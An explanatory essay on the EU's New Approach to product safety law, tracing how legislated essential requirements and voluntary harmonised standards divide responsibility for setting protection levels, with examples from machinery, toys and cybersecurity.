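# The EU New Approach: Legislated Safety Objectives, Technical Standards and Catastrophic AI Risk

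## How EU product law divided the work between legislators and standards bodies

The European Union has used the New Approach to write much of its product safety law since 1985. The legislator sets out in binding law the result a product must achieve, for example that a machine must not injure its operator. Private standards bodies then write technical documents describing how manufacturers can achieve that result. The method takes its name from the Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), in which the governments of the ten member states at the time approved it. The first products it covered were pressure vessels, toys and machinery. In 2024 the EU applied the same method to high-risk AI systems in its AI Act.

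Governments adopted this division of work to solve a trade problem, but it also affects who decides what level of safety is enough. Falke and Joerges (1991), in *“Traditional” Harmonisation Policy, European Consumer Protection Programmes and the New Approach*, found that the European Commission, which proposes European laws, justified the reform mainly by problems in the legislative process and did not clearly address how it would affect product safety policy.

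### Why national product rules blocked trade

The Treaty of Rome of 1957 founded the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, and promised free movement of goods. The member states soon abolished customs duties and quotas among themselves, but differing national product rules remained as a barrier to trade. *A New Community Standards Policy* (1990), a brochure for businesses from the Commission of the European Communities, distinguishes the legal requirements that parliaments enact, the standards that private national bodies publish (DIN in Germany, BSI in Britain), and the tests that show whether a product meets either. Standards were formally voluntary but often had nearly the force of law, because regulations and insurance claims referred to them.

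A firm that wanted to sell lifts in several countries therefore had to build several versions, and to pay for new tests wherever one state refused to recognise another's. One lift manufacturer estimated that these differences accounted for 8 to 10 per cent of its total production costs. The figure comes from a single firm and was passed on by an institution that was promoting the single market, but the reason for the extra cost is clear, since short production runs cost more per unit.

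Some national rules served to protect the home market from foreign competition, while others had grown out of decades of safety practice, and Falke and Joerges thought it often hard to tell the two apart. Both kinds of rule favoured domestic producers. The Commission observed in 1980 that national standards bodies took the views and manufacturing processes of domestic firms into account, and that these firms knew about coming changes before their foreign competitors did.

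### Harmonisation in full technical detail

The obvious remedy was a common rule. Article 100 of the Treaty allowed the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, to align national laws by unanimously adopting directives, which each state must then turn into its own law. In May 1969 the Council set itself a programme of 114 directives on industrial products, all due by the end of 1970. Falke and Joerges call this "utterly unrealistic". By their count, the Council had adopted ten by the end of 1970. It adopted the hundredth in June 1978.

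Most of these directives contained detailed technical specifications, and the unanimity rule let any government block a text over a test procedure as easily as over a real question of safety. The Council legislated for cars part by part, with separate directives on rear-view mirrors, headrests, reversing lights and wheel covers, and by 1985 the car directives filled 602 pages. The headrest directive took from December 1974 to October 1978. The Commission of the European Communities admitted that the technology had sometimes changed by the time ministers agreed.

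The detail in the directives was not the only cause of delay. Part of the backlog on cars came from a dispute over whether manufacturers outside the Community should benefit from the common approval system, and some fifteen directives waited about nine years before the Council passed them as a package in September 1984. Even so, the gap between the Council's output and that of the national standards bodies was growing. In 1984, one of its most productive years, the Council adopted 16 of these directives, while DIN issued 1,418 standards and BSI 609. A directive usually covers much more than a standard, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the Community clearly could not keep up by legislating product by product.

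In 1978 the Commission had proposed a framework directive on construction products under which the Council would settle the general rules and the Commission would fill in the detail. The proposal failed, partly because member states did not want to give the Commission so much power and industry did not want detailed regulation from a central bureaucracy. In 1985 the governments entrusted the detail to private standards bodies instead. By then impatience was widespread. In March of that year the British trade minister Paul Channon told Parliament that technical harmonisation had "proved disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

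### Two forerunners: electrical equipment and a blackcurrant liqueur

Lawmakers already had a working model in the Low Voltage Directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 19 February 1973 on the harmonization of the laws* (1973). It covers electrical equipment rated between 50 and 1,000 volts for alternating current and between 75 and 1,500 volts for direct current, and it contains hardly any technical specifications. Its core is a general duty to sell only equipment that does not endanger people, domestic animals or property when it is properly installed and maintained and used for its purpose. A short annex lists safety objectives, including protection against electric contact and insulation suited to foreseeable conditions.

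Article 5 required national authorities to treat equipment as meeting the general duty if it met harmonised standards, which national standards bodies drew up by common agreement. Where none existed yet, authorities had to accept equipment that followed published international rules or, failing those, the standards of the country of manufacture, provided these gave an equivalent level of safety. A manufacturer facing a challenge could also submit a report from an independent body. A state that banned a product on safety grounds had to tell the Commission whether the standards fell short or the manufacturer had applied them wrongly.

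For more than a decade this was the only directive of its type. Falke and Joerges doubted that its technique would work in other sectors, because it relied on conditions peculiar to the electrical sector, where international and European standardisation was far advanced. In 1986 CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical equipment, had 501 standards and similar documents, while its sister body CEN had three for toy safety. The German author Röhling had also objected to the technique on principle as early as 1972, complaining that it gave industrial organisations wide powers to set the level of safety.

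The other push came from the Court of Justice, the Community's highest court. Rewe, a German retailer, wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. The authorities refused because German law required fruit liqueurs to have at least 25 per cent. In its *Judgment of the Court* in Case 120/78, of 20 February 1979, the Court held that the Treaty's ban on import quotas and measures of equivalent effect covered such a minimum when it was applied to drinks lawfully produced and marketed in another member state. States could still keep rules that were necessary to meet overriding needs such as public health or consumer protection.

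The Commission read the judgment broadly. In a communication of October 1980 it announced mutual recognition, under which a state may not in principle forbid the sale of a product lawfully made and marketed in another state, even if its producers follow different technical rules. Germany had warned the Court that the state with the lowest requirements would end up legislating for everyone. Falke and Joerges reviewed the later cases and found that this had not happened, because the Court respected genuine protective rules more than the Commission's account suggested.

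Importers could challenge rules such as those on the strength of liqueurs in court, one case at a time. National safety rules with a real purpose survived such challenges and continued to block trade, so the Community still needed common legislation only for these. The Low Voltage Directive showed how short that legislation could be.

### The Council Resolution of 7 May 1985

In an annex to the 1985 resolution the Council of the European Communities set out four principles:

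- Harmonising laws contain only the essential safety requirements, or other requirements in the general interest, that products must meet. Products that meet them move freely throughout the Community.
- Standards organisations draw up the technical specifications that manufacturers need, taking into account the current stage of technology.
- These specifications remain voluntary standards.
- National authorities must presume that a product made to harmonised standards meets the essential requirements.

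A manufacturer may ignore the standards, but it must then prove by other means that its product meets the essential requirements. If it follows the standards, its product is presumed to conform, though the authorities can still rebut that presumption. The Council thought the system would work only if the standards guaranteed quality with regard to the essential requirements and public authorities kept their responsibility for safety. The Commission was to secure that quality by giving the standards bodies formal mandates. The essential requirements had to be precise enough to enforce even where no standard existed, so that the authorities could keep their responsibility.

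The governments did not think the method suited every area. To choose the first areas, they required that it be possible to draw a real distinction between essential requirements and manufacturing specifications, among other criteria. Where the authorities could protect citizens only by writing many specifications into the law, the approach "would have little sense". The resolution therefore favoured starting with safety rather than health protection. Standards bodies also had to cover the area already or be able to cover it later.

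The first law of the new type, on simple pressure vessels, passed on 25 June 1987. Toys followed in 1988 and machinery in 1989. It is hard to say how much of this speed came from the New Approach, because the Single European Act, a revision of the Treaty that took effect on 1 July 1987, widened the scope for majority voting in the Council. The pressure vessels directive passed while unanimity was still required, but the later two did not need it. Some of the delay also shifted to the standards bodies, which the Commission of the European Communities was already asking to work faster at the end of 1989 to support the new laws. The older method of writing specifications into the law itself never disappeared. CEN's *The 'New Approach'*, an explanatory page last dated 2019, lists cars, food and cosmetics as areas where it continues.

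### A power press and the people who answer for it

A power press drives a tool down onto sheet metal, and a worker who feeds it by hand can lose fingers. The manufacturer is primarily responsible for preventing this, and under the Machinery Directive of 1989 may sell the press only if it meets the directive's essential requirements. One requires the manufacturer to design moving parts to prevent dangerous contact, or else fit guards or protective devices. The law does not set the distance between the tool and a light curtain, the device that stops the press when a hand breaks its beam. That distance depends on how fast a hand moves and how long the press takes to stop, and the standards give the method for calculating it.

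Three private organisations adopt European standards. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, covers most products, including the mechanical side of machinery. CENELEC covers electrical equipment, such as the wiring of the press. ETSI, the telecommunications institute, would matter here only if the press had a radio link. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies, including DIN.

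Before selling a product, the manufacturer goes through conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets the law. It compiles a technical file with drawings and signs a declaration of conformity. For most machines, no one else takes part. The procedure is stricter for more dangerous machines, such as hand-fed presses. The Commission of the European Communities' summary also lists chain saws and metal shears. The stricter procedure may involve a notified body, an independent testing or certification organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated and reported to the Commission. Under the 2006 version of the directive, the maker of a hand-fed press can still assess the machine itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body.

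The manufacturer then affixes the CE marking, and authorities in every member state then allow the press onto their market. The marking is the manufacturer's statement that the product complies with the law. No public authority has approved the press at this point, and the 1985 resolution ruled out general state checks before sale, except where a particular directive requires them.

Public control comes mostly through market surveillance, in which national authorities make spot checks on products already on the market. Where they have good reason to doubt a product, they can demand the manufacturer's test data, and under the 1985 outline a refusal is enough reason to doubt the presumption of conformity. They can take a dangerous press off the market even if it carries the CE marking. The state must then tell the Commission why, and if the danger comes from a flaw in the standard, the Commission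 can end the presumption of conformity for products that follow that standard.

### What the EU added in 2008 and 2012

The four principles have outlasted the directives of the 1980s, but the EU has since set firmer rules for applying them. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 aligned procedures that had come to differ between directives. Regulation 765/2008 set common rules for market surveillance, the CE marking and accreditation (the official check on the competence of testing bodies). Decision 768/2008 is a template for future product laws, with standard definitions, duties for manufacturers, importers and distributors, and a set of conformity assessment procedures to choose from. Its Article 3 restates the rule that such laws should set only essential requirements. Regulation 1025/2012 then gave standardisation its own legal basis. It names CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the European standardisation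 organisations, lays down how the Commission requests standards from them and how a member state can object to a standard, and requires the three organisations to help small firms, consumer groups, environmental groups and workers' representatives take part. Since 2021, Regulation 2019/1020 has governed most market surveillance.

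## Essential requirements: what the legislator has to decide

An essential requirement is a binding provision of EU product law that states the result a product must achieve, or the hazard its maker must deal with, to protect safety or another public interest, but leaves the technical solution open. This definition follows the European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a non-binding handbook on product law. For example, the rule that a power press must keep its moving parts away from the operator's hands is an essential requirement, while the distance between the tool and the light curtain is a technical specification, because a manufacturer could use a fixed guard instead.

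In an earlier edition, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2016* (2016), the Commission traced the word "essential" to the Cassis de Dijon judgment. It read the judgment as allowing a member state to keep out goods from another only if they failed essential requirements. On this reading, a requirement is essential if its breach justifies keeping a product off the market, and EU harmonising laws should contain no other kind.

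Some essential requirements address a hazard, such as flammability or electric shock. Others concern the product's materials, design or instructions, or state only a general aim of protection with examples. The manufacturer must carry out a risk analysis to identify every risk the product may pose, determine which requirements apply and record how it meets them. It must do this even if it follows a harmonised standard, because the standard may not cover all the product's risks.

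### The rule in Article 3 and its exception

For the protection of public interests, Article 3 of Decision 768/2008, the template for product laws, requires product legislation to restrict itself to the essential requirements "determining the level of such protection" and to express them "in terms of the results to be achieved". The legislator therefore has to decide how much protection people get and state that decision as an outcome.

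Lawmakers comply with Article 3 only if a reader can tell from the requirement both what the product must achieve and how much of it is enough. A law that prescribes a steel guard of a certain thickness fixes a design without specifying how safe the worker has to be. A law that merely requires a machine to be safe names an outcome but not the level of safety required.

As an exception, the law itself may contain detailed specifications where essential requirements are "not possible or not appropriate" for adequately protecting consumers, public health, the environment or other public interests. The recitals (explanatory preamble) to *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) widen these grounds slightly by adding "clarity and practicability". Lawmakers who cannot word an outcome clearly may thus write the technical detail into the law instead.

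Railways take a middle course. According to the Blue Guide, each part of the rail system has a technical specification for interoperability, which spells out the essential requirements. The Commission adopts these specifications as binding rules, so a public authority fills in the detail. The European Parliament and Council accepted that fields with comprehensive legal systems of their own, including medicines, food and chemicals, might need other solutions.

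According to its recitals, the Decision cannot legally bind later lawmakers to either the rule or the exception. The recitals describe it as a "clear political commitment" and say that lawmakers should give reasons when they depart from its template. The Decision therefore does not invalidate a product law that leaves the level of protection vague.

Under the second paragraph of Article 3, harmonised standards are to express the essential requirements in technical terms and give a presumption of conformity, "while maintaining the possibility of setting the level of protection by other means". Read literally, this makes standards one of the means of setting the level, which the first paragraph reserves for legislation. The drafters probably meant only that manufacturers may choose solutions other than the standard. But the difficulty is real, because anyone who puts a required result into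 technical terms often has to say how much of it is enough.

### The drafting test of 1985

In its 1985 resolution, the Council of the European Communities wanted essential requirements to be precise enough to create obligations that authorities could enforce once each state had turned the directive into national law. It also wanted certification bodies to be able to certify products against them "straight away", even without standards. The requirements' level of detail would depend on the subject, and only a new Council directive could amend them.

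Under the 1985 outline, a manufacturer that followed no standard, for example because its product was new, had to obtain an attestation from an independent body, which could judge the product only by the words of the law. A government that thought a standard too weak also had to rely on those words, since it needed something other than the standard to measure the standard against. If a requirement has no definite meaning without a standard, manufacturers have little real choice about following the standard, and nobody can easily show that it is too weak.

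In 2008 the Parliament and the Council repeated the test in softer terms. It must still be possible to assess conformity when harmonised standards don't exist or the manufacturer chooses not to apply them, but the recital no longer mentions certification bodies or uses the words "straight away". The Blue Guide adds that the essential requirements should also help the Commission write its requests to the standards bodies.

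A requirement can pass the enforcement half of the test and still be hard to certify against. Judges routinely apply words such as "reasonable", but usually after an accident, when they have the facts in front of them. A certification body has to decide before the product has hurt anyone, and a manufacturer that assesses its own product has to decide before selling any. Both need to know in advance what counts as compliance.

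Precision has also become more important as the EU has moved from directives to regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The *Machinery Regulation* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, is meant to set uniform rules with no room for "divergent implementation by Member States". National parliaments therefore no longer write their own versions of the requirements, in which they could clarify what the EU text leaves open.

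### A limit on lead in toys

The Toy Safety Directive of 2009 includes a table that limits how much of certain chemical elements may migrate out of a toy. For lead, the limit is 2.0 milligrams per kilogram in dry or pliable material, such as chalk or modelling clay, and 23 milligrams per kilogram in material that a child could scrape off, such as paint. The table is about as precise as an essential requirement can be, but it still states a result. Manufacturers may use any paint that does not release too much lead.

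An inspector can enforce this limit by having a toy tested in a laboratory, without a harmonised standard. The lawmakers also decided for themselves how much risk to accept. The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, concluded in 2010 that there was no evidence of a threshold below which lead does no harm to the developing brain. Any limit above zero therefore accepts some risk to children, and the science alone could not determine the right figure. In 2017 the Council lowered the limit for dry material from 13.5 milligrams to the present 2.0.

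The lead limit still leaves the test method open, and the reading depends on the strength of the acid used to extract the lead and the length of the test. The European standard EN 71-3 uses dilute hydrochloric acid, which imitates the acid in a child's stomach. Laboratories using different methods could disagree about a toy close to the limit, but probably not about one far above it. Chemicals without a limit come under a general duty that toys must not endanger health, so an inspector has to argue from toxicology that a toy breaches it.

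### Moving parts on a machine

Machinery law describes the required result without setting a number, as in the rule on a power press's moving parts. Adam Leon Smith's *What are Essential Requirements?* quotes the Machinery Directive's broader principle that people must be able to operate, adjust and maintain a machine "without putting persons at risk".

If an inspector finds a press with an open tool and nothing to stop the operator reaching it, the essential requirement is enough to take the press off the market without a standard. The result is physical, and anyone can see that a hand fits into the gap.

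A press with a light curtain is harder to inspect without the standard, because the inspector must judge whether the curtain is far enough from the tool without the standard's method of calculating the distance. The Blue Guide allows manufacturers to rely on general engineering and scientific knowledge in place of a standard, and an inspector can use the same knowledge. Enforcement without a standard is therefore possible, but the inspector has to supply the figures and defend them if the manufacturer objects.

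The requirement also does not specify how reliable the protective device must be. Any light curtain can fail, and one that fails dangerously once in a thousand years protects the worker better than one that fails dangerously once in ten years. The legislator has decided that the worker's hand must not reach the tool and has accepted that some residual risk may remain, but has set no limit on that risk, so the manufacturer or the standards body has to choose one. For machines, decades of accident records and engineering practice narrow the choice, which may be why the gap causes less trouble than the wording suggests.

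### An "appropriate" level of cybersecurity

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies the New Approach to hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks, from smart door locks to operating systems. Its first essential requirement is that makers design, develop and produce these products to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Deciding what is "appropriate" requires weighing the danger against the effort of preventing it, and the Act does not specify how much effort a given danger justifies.

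Some parts of the Act are more specific than the general requirement and easier to enforce. Among other things, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and manufacturers must assess their products' cybersecurity risks. An inspector could act against a smart lock if its maker had done no assessment or had shipped it with a flaw that attackers were already using.

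Suppose, however, that the lock keeps out a curious neighbour but not a burglar with specialist equipment. To call its security inappropriate, the inspector would have to decide which attackers the lock must withstand and how much extra its buyers should pay. The manufacturer answers these questions first, in its own risk assessment. The inspector can challenge poor reasoning or a plainly reckless answer, but the law sets no threshold for less clear cases. An honest certifier working without standards would face the same problem and have to invent the required level of security before applying it.

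The Act sorts some products into classes by their importance for security. A product's class affects how strict the conformity assessment is, but the Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity for all of them.

The Commission expects standards to supply much of the missing content. In *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* (November 2026), it told businesses that the standard would clarify what "secure by design" and a risk-based approach to cybersecurity mean in practice. That standard contains only generic principles for managing cybersecurity over the life of a product. More than 30 others are in preparation, and some will set detailed requirements for particular types of product. Businesses can already read the legal duty, but for many products they will learn what it requires in practice from standards that private bodies have not yet finished.

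### The Parliament's call for precision

The European Parliament saw this danger in general terms well before the Cyber Resilience Act. In a non-binding resolution of 21 October 2010 on the future of European standardisation, it urged legislators to be "highly vigilant and precise" when defining essential requirements, and the European Commission to state the objectives of the standards work just as clearly. The Commission's *Vademecum on European Standardisation in support of Union Legislation and policies* (2015), a guide to how it requests standards, quotes the resolution.

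That extract omits the start of the paragraph, which appears in the Dutch version of the committee report behind the resolution, the European Parliament's *Verslag over de toekomst van de Europese normalisatie* (2010). The committee wanted a clear dividing line between legislation and standardisation, so that nobody would misunderstand the law's aims or its intended level of protection.

The sentence about the standards bodies does not quite fit the clear line that the Parliament asked for in the same paragraph. In the English text, their role should be limited to defining the technical means of reaching the legislator's goals "as well as ensuring a high level of protection". The last words could describe either a task of the standards bodies or a goal of the whole system. The Dutch text settles this, because it limits the standards bodies to defining the technical means "and to" ensuring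 a high level of protection. The Parliament therefore gave them a part in securing the level of protection.

One can read this modestly, as a demand that standards not weaken the law. That reading works well for lead in toys, where it means only that the test method must not pass toys that contain too much lead. It does not help with "appropriate" cybersecurity, because a standards body cannot ensure a high level of security without first deciding what that level is.

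In the same report the committee favoured extending the use of standards to laws and policies beyond the single market. Eight years later ECOS, an environmental group that works on standards, warned in *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) that the distinction between political and technical questions was blurring as standards spread into areas of public interest. It thought policy-makers risked delegating political decisions to the standards organisations. ECOS has an interest in a greater say for groups like itself, but the cybersecurity example gives its warning some support.

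### The case for open wording

Legislators have good reasons not to write everything into the law. The European Commission argues in the Blue Guide that laws built on essential requirements need no regular updating for technical progress, because assessors judge a product by the technical know-how available when it reaches the market. For example, a duty to keep hands away from moving parts covers a camera-based safety system that nobody had thought of when lawmakers wrote the duty. By contrast, the Council had to pass a new directive to change the lead limit.

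Open wording also leaves manufacturers free to find a better or cheaper solution. Smith adds that standards bodies can revise a standard faster than legislators can revise a law, and that the experts who write standards should, at least in theory, know the subject better than legislators. Broad duties can cover hazards that a fixed list misses, as when the general duty covers chemicals missing from the toy table. The history of the 602 pages of car directives is also a reason to be wary of returning to detailed legislation.

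Smith also accepts that essential requirements "might seem vague" and sees it as a strength of the system that harmonised standards then supply clear, testable criteria. This is a sensible description of how firms use standards, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1985 test, under which a certifier should be able to work from the requirement alone.

Most of these arguments support leaving the means open, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving the level of protection open. The lead limit sets a maximum while leaving manufacturers free to choose their materials. Technical progress may be a reason to tighten such a limit, as the Council did in 2017, but it is not a reason to set none. Where a law defines the required level only as "appropriate", that level can rise or fall as practice changes, without any vote, although the ministers of 1985 wanted the requirements to change only through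 a new directive.

A better defence of "appropriate" is that no single level of security would make sense for so many different products. Failures in a smart lock and an operating system have very different consequences, and attackers adapt to defences, unlike the hazards of a metal press. Lawmakers could hardly have expressed all this in one number. But the Commission's 2016 guide presents a wide mix of products as a reason for caution about the method itself, since products under one law must be similar enough for common essential requirements to apply. Lawmakers could also have set different outcomes for different classes of product, or had the Commission adopt binding specifications as it does for railways. Either would have taken longer and required them to argue openly about how much security is enough.

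## Harmonised standards: how a voluntary document acquires legal effect

Following the standards that businesses are awaiting under the Cyber Resilience Act will be voluntary. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), which governs the standards bodies' work, defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A harmonised standard differs from other European standards only in that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI adopts it at the Commission's request, to help apply an EU product law.

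A harmonised standard gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it by publishing its number and title in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Products made to the standard then receive the presumption of conformity. In its guide to standardisation requests, the Commission calls this technique indirect referencing. The law refers to harmonised standards in general, and the Commission later specifies which ones count. Legislators can also name a particular standard in the law and make it compulsory, but Commission policy is to avoid that.

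Only about 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report on Commission plans of October 2026.

### From the request to a draft

Engineers wrote CEN's safety standard for mechanical power presses, for example, with the Machinery Directive in mind. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to align their machinery standards with the new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027.

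The Commission announces most requests in an annual work programme. It consults the standards bodies and the EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. It then puts the request to a committee of member state officials, who can block it by a qualified majority. The request sets a deadline and states what the document must contain. The Commission could therefore use it to specify a level of protection that the law leaves open, such as how reliable a light curtain must be.

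The standards bodies may refuse a request, and each has one month to say whether it accepts. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request, take on the work items it needs, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. This restriction has most effect at ETSI, where individual companies are members. It also seems to shut out some members of CEN, because the Regulation recognises only national bodies that a member state has notified to the Commission. Britain's BSI, for example, still belongs to CEN but no longer meets this condition.

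Once CEN accepts, its technical committee on the safety of machine tools takes over. National standards bodies send delegates, who typically work for press manufacturers, firms that use presses, testing institutes or occupational safety authorities. Consumer and worker organisations can take part and comment but not vote. The Regulation requires the standard to be based on consensus, which in standards work means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. A determined minority can therefore delay a text but not veto it. While the work goes on, national bodies may not publish a standard that would undermine it.

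### Enquiry, vote and the mapping annex

CEN then sends the draft out for enquiry. Each national body publishes it at home, gathers comments for about three months and returns them with a national position. The committee works through the comments, and the revised text goes to a formal vote, which CEN can skip if the enquiry has already shown enough support. CEN gives larger countries' votes more weight, and approval takes more than a simple majority of the weighted vote. Every member must then publish the standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, even if it voted against the new standard. A press maker in Stuttgart therefore buys a DIN edition of the same text that a competitor in Lyon buys from the French standards body.

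A harmonised standard carries an additional annex, usually numbered ZA, with a table that matches the essential requirements of the law to the clauses of the standard that deal with them. For the press, one row would pair the requirement on moving parts with the clauses on guards and light curtains. The annex may also list requirements that the standard leaves out. It shows manufacturers and inspectors which legal duties the standard is meant to cover, without adding technical content.

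### Assessment and citation

Under the Regulation, the Commission and the standards body together assess whether the document complies with the original request. If the Commission is also satisfied that the standard meets the legal requirements "which it aims to cover", it must publish the reference "without delay".

In practice the Commission pays outside experts, known as HAS consultants (from "harmonised standards"), to do much of the reviewing. They compare drafts with the request and the law, usually around the enquiry and again before the final vote, and report whether the text complies. Their view does not bind the Commission, but a committee that ignores a negative report risks finishing a standard that the Commission will not cite. The consultant for the press standard has to judge whether its clauses give enough protection, which is hard where the law sets no figure.

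The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average to produce, according to Gândul. It gave the figure in support of its own reform proposal, and the average covers very different kinds of standards, but six years is long compared with the deadlines in legislation. Manufacturers, for example, have three years to prepare for the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act.

### What the presumption covers

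Under the 2008 template for product laws, products that conform to cited harmonised standards "or parts thereof" are presumed to meet the requirements that those standards or parts cover. The presumption does not extend to other requirements.

If the standard covers crushing and cutting but not the radio link in the remote control, the manufacturer has no presumption of conformity for the radio link. A manufacturer that follows the clauses on guards but replaces the clauses on stopping time with its own method has the presumption only for the guards. An edition that the Commission has not cited gives no presumption, even if it is newer and stricter. The presumption also does not cover hazards that the committee never considered, such as those of a robot arm that the manufacturer has added to feed the press. The manufacturer has to identify these hazards in its own risk assessment.

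Within those limits, the presumption shifts the burden of argument to the inspector. An inspector who doubts that the press's light curtain is far enough from the tool has to give a reason and cannot simply demand proof, because the maker has followed the method set out in the standard.

Authorities can rebut the presumption if the press does not meet the standard, perhaps because the maker measured the stopping time wrongly or production drifted from the tested design. They can also rebut it if the standard itself falls short of the law. Under the template, authorities can make a manufacturer remove the risk or take the product off the market even when a dangerous product meets every legal requirement. The presumption spares a careful manufacturer from having to prove everything from scratch, but it gives no right to keep selling a dangerous press.

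### Manufacturers who do without the standard

A manufacturer that does not follow the standard must describe in its technical file how it met each applicable essential requirement, and include the supporting calculations and test reports. The template does not require it to show that its solution matches the standard. Still, an inspector or a court will often start with the industry's agreed standard as a benchmark, so a manufacturer whose press stops more slowly than the standard allows should expect to explain why.

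For many products that is the only difference, and manufacturers have a real choice about whether to apply the standard. They have much less of a choice where the law lets them assess their own products only if they apply it, as with hand-fed presses and toys. By applying the standard in these cases, they avoid a notified body's fee, the wait, and the risk that an outside examiner will disagree.

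*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reports that when no standard is available, businesses often face costly third-party assessments, reach the market later and become less competitive. A firm that rejects an existing standard faces the same problems, and few small firms can afford to do so.

Buyers add to the pressure to follow the standard. The European Commission's guide notes that under EU procurement law public purchasers should describe what they want primarily by reference to national standards that implement European ones. The standard remains voluntary in law, but a press maker who departs from it may have to pay for a notified body's assessment and still persuade customers who specified the standard.

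The saving weakens public protection because it removes the outside examiner for the very products that legislators thought dangerous enough to need one. They accept this because they assume the standard is good. If the standard is weak, manufacturers can still use it to assess hazardous machines themselves, with no independent body examining the design before sale.

### How public authorities can limit a standard's effect

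The Commission's first control is to refuse to cite a standard. Firms can still buy and follow the standard, and its contents may help to persuade an inspector, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, as it did in January 2025 with the EN 18031 series, three cybersecurity standards for radio equipment such as baby monitors and smart watches. Some clauses allowed users to choose not to set a password. The Commission decided that these clauses give no presumption of conformity to devices that offer that choice. Radio equipment law allows makers to assess their own compliance with these security requirements only if they fully apply cited standards, so the maker of such a device must also involve a notified body. The Commission considered the defect clear enough to act on, although the law behind the standards does not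 mention passwords.

Outside the Commission, only a member state or the European Parliament can start the process, by lodging a formal objection under Article 11 of the Regulation. Manufacturers, trade unions and consumer groups have to persuade one of them to act. The objector must explain in detail why the standard does not "entirely satisfy" the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission notifies interested parties, consults the committee for the law in question or other experts, and then decides whether to publish, restrict, maintain or withdraw the reference. If necessary, it asks the standards body for a revision. The Commission must also publish information about these decisions, and its web page *Notification system* exists partly for that purpose.

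The procedure makes it easier to stop a standard before citation than afterwards. The member states' committee only advises the Commission on whether to publish a reference, but a qualified majority of member states can block a decision to withdraw or restrict one already published. This protects manufacturers, who may have designed whole product lines around a cited standard, but it can also make a mistake at the citation stage hard to undo.

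Machinery law requires that a driver be able to see well enough to operate the machine "in complete safety" for the driver and for exposed persons, and that the operator be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zones. Germany lodged a formal objection to EN 474-1, the general safety standard for earth-moving machinery, because of its clause on the operator's field of view. An excavator could meet the clause and still have areas around it where the driver could not see a person.

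The Commission agreed, but only for hydraulic excavators. It kept the standard, as amended in 2013, on its list, with a warning that for these machines the visibility clause gives no presumption of conformity with the two requirements. Excavator makers could still use the rest of the standard, but they had to show for themselves that the driver could see enough, for example by adding cameras or mirrors. The clause kept its effect for other earth-moving machines.

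Germany could win this argument because the law required that the driver be able to see the people around the machine, and an objector could check the clause against that requirement. If the law had asked only for "appropriate" visibility, the objection would have been much harder to win.

### Common specifications

Where no suitable standard exists to cite, the Commission can in some fields write the technical detail itself, in common specifications. It adopts these by implementing act, a type of binding decision on which member state officials vote. A product that follows them is presumed to comply with the product law, just like one that follows a cited standard. Kommerskollegium counted ten product laws that already provided for common specifications.

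Common specifications are usually a fallback. Under the Machinery Regulation, for instance, the Commission can adopt them only if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something that does not comply with the request. When a suitable standard appears, it replaces the common specification. Under medical device law, by contrast, manufacturers must follow common specifications unless they can justify a solution that is at least as safe, which makes the specifications close to compulsory.

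The Commission argues for using them more widely because harmonised standards are missing. Kommerskollegium attributes part of the delay to growing technological complexity, but a legal dispute also contributes. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on public access to harmonised standards. According to the brief, the standards bodies have since provided no harmonised standards for citation that are based on texts from ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations. ISO and IEC were in litigation with the Commission when the brief appeared. CEN's press standard shares its text with ISO, so a revised edition could be held up by the same dispute, however good its clauses are.

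CEN, CENELEC and many industry associations want common specifications to remain a last resort. They argue that these specifications would duplicate their work and draw experts away from it. They also have a commercial interest, since the national standards bodies sell standards and a common specification is free to read. Kommerskollegium, which sells no standards, reaches much the same conclusion. It found it unclear who would draft common specifications, who could take part and whether anything would replace the consultation that precedes a request to the standards bodies. It also pointed out that, under World Trade Organization rules, technical regulations are expected to build on international standards. The Commission faces a copyright dispute if it uses ISO or IEC text, but European rules may diverge from those of other markets if it does not.

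The objection about process is the hardest to answer. The Commission employs few people who design presses, so it would have to rely on the same experts who sit on CEN's committees, without the public enquiry that exposes their work to criticism. However, a public authority adopts common specifications, and governments vote on them. This is an advantage when the technical detail also determines how much risk workers must bear.

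### The Omnibus IV package

In May 2025 the Commission proposed extending common specifications to sixteen more directives and regulations, as part of a simplification package called Omnibus IV. These include the laws on lifts, pressure equipment and low-voltage electrical equipment, the last of which succeeded the 1973 directive. Kommerskollegium criticised the proposal because it defined the conditions for using common specifications vaguely and did not explicitly require the Commission to consider harmonised standards first. Under that wording, common specifications could have replaced harmonised standards instead of serving only as a fallback.

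The Council responded to this concern in its negotiating position. According to a Council press release reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, the Council aligned the text with the new Toy Safety Regulation and made clear that common specifications should be used only where harmonised standards are unavailable or insufficient. Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved* reports that the Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on 9 June 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* (2026) describes the same two conditions in the agreed text.

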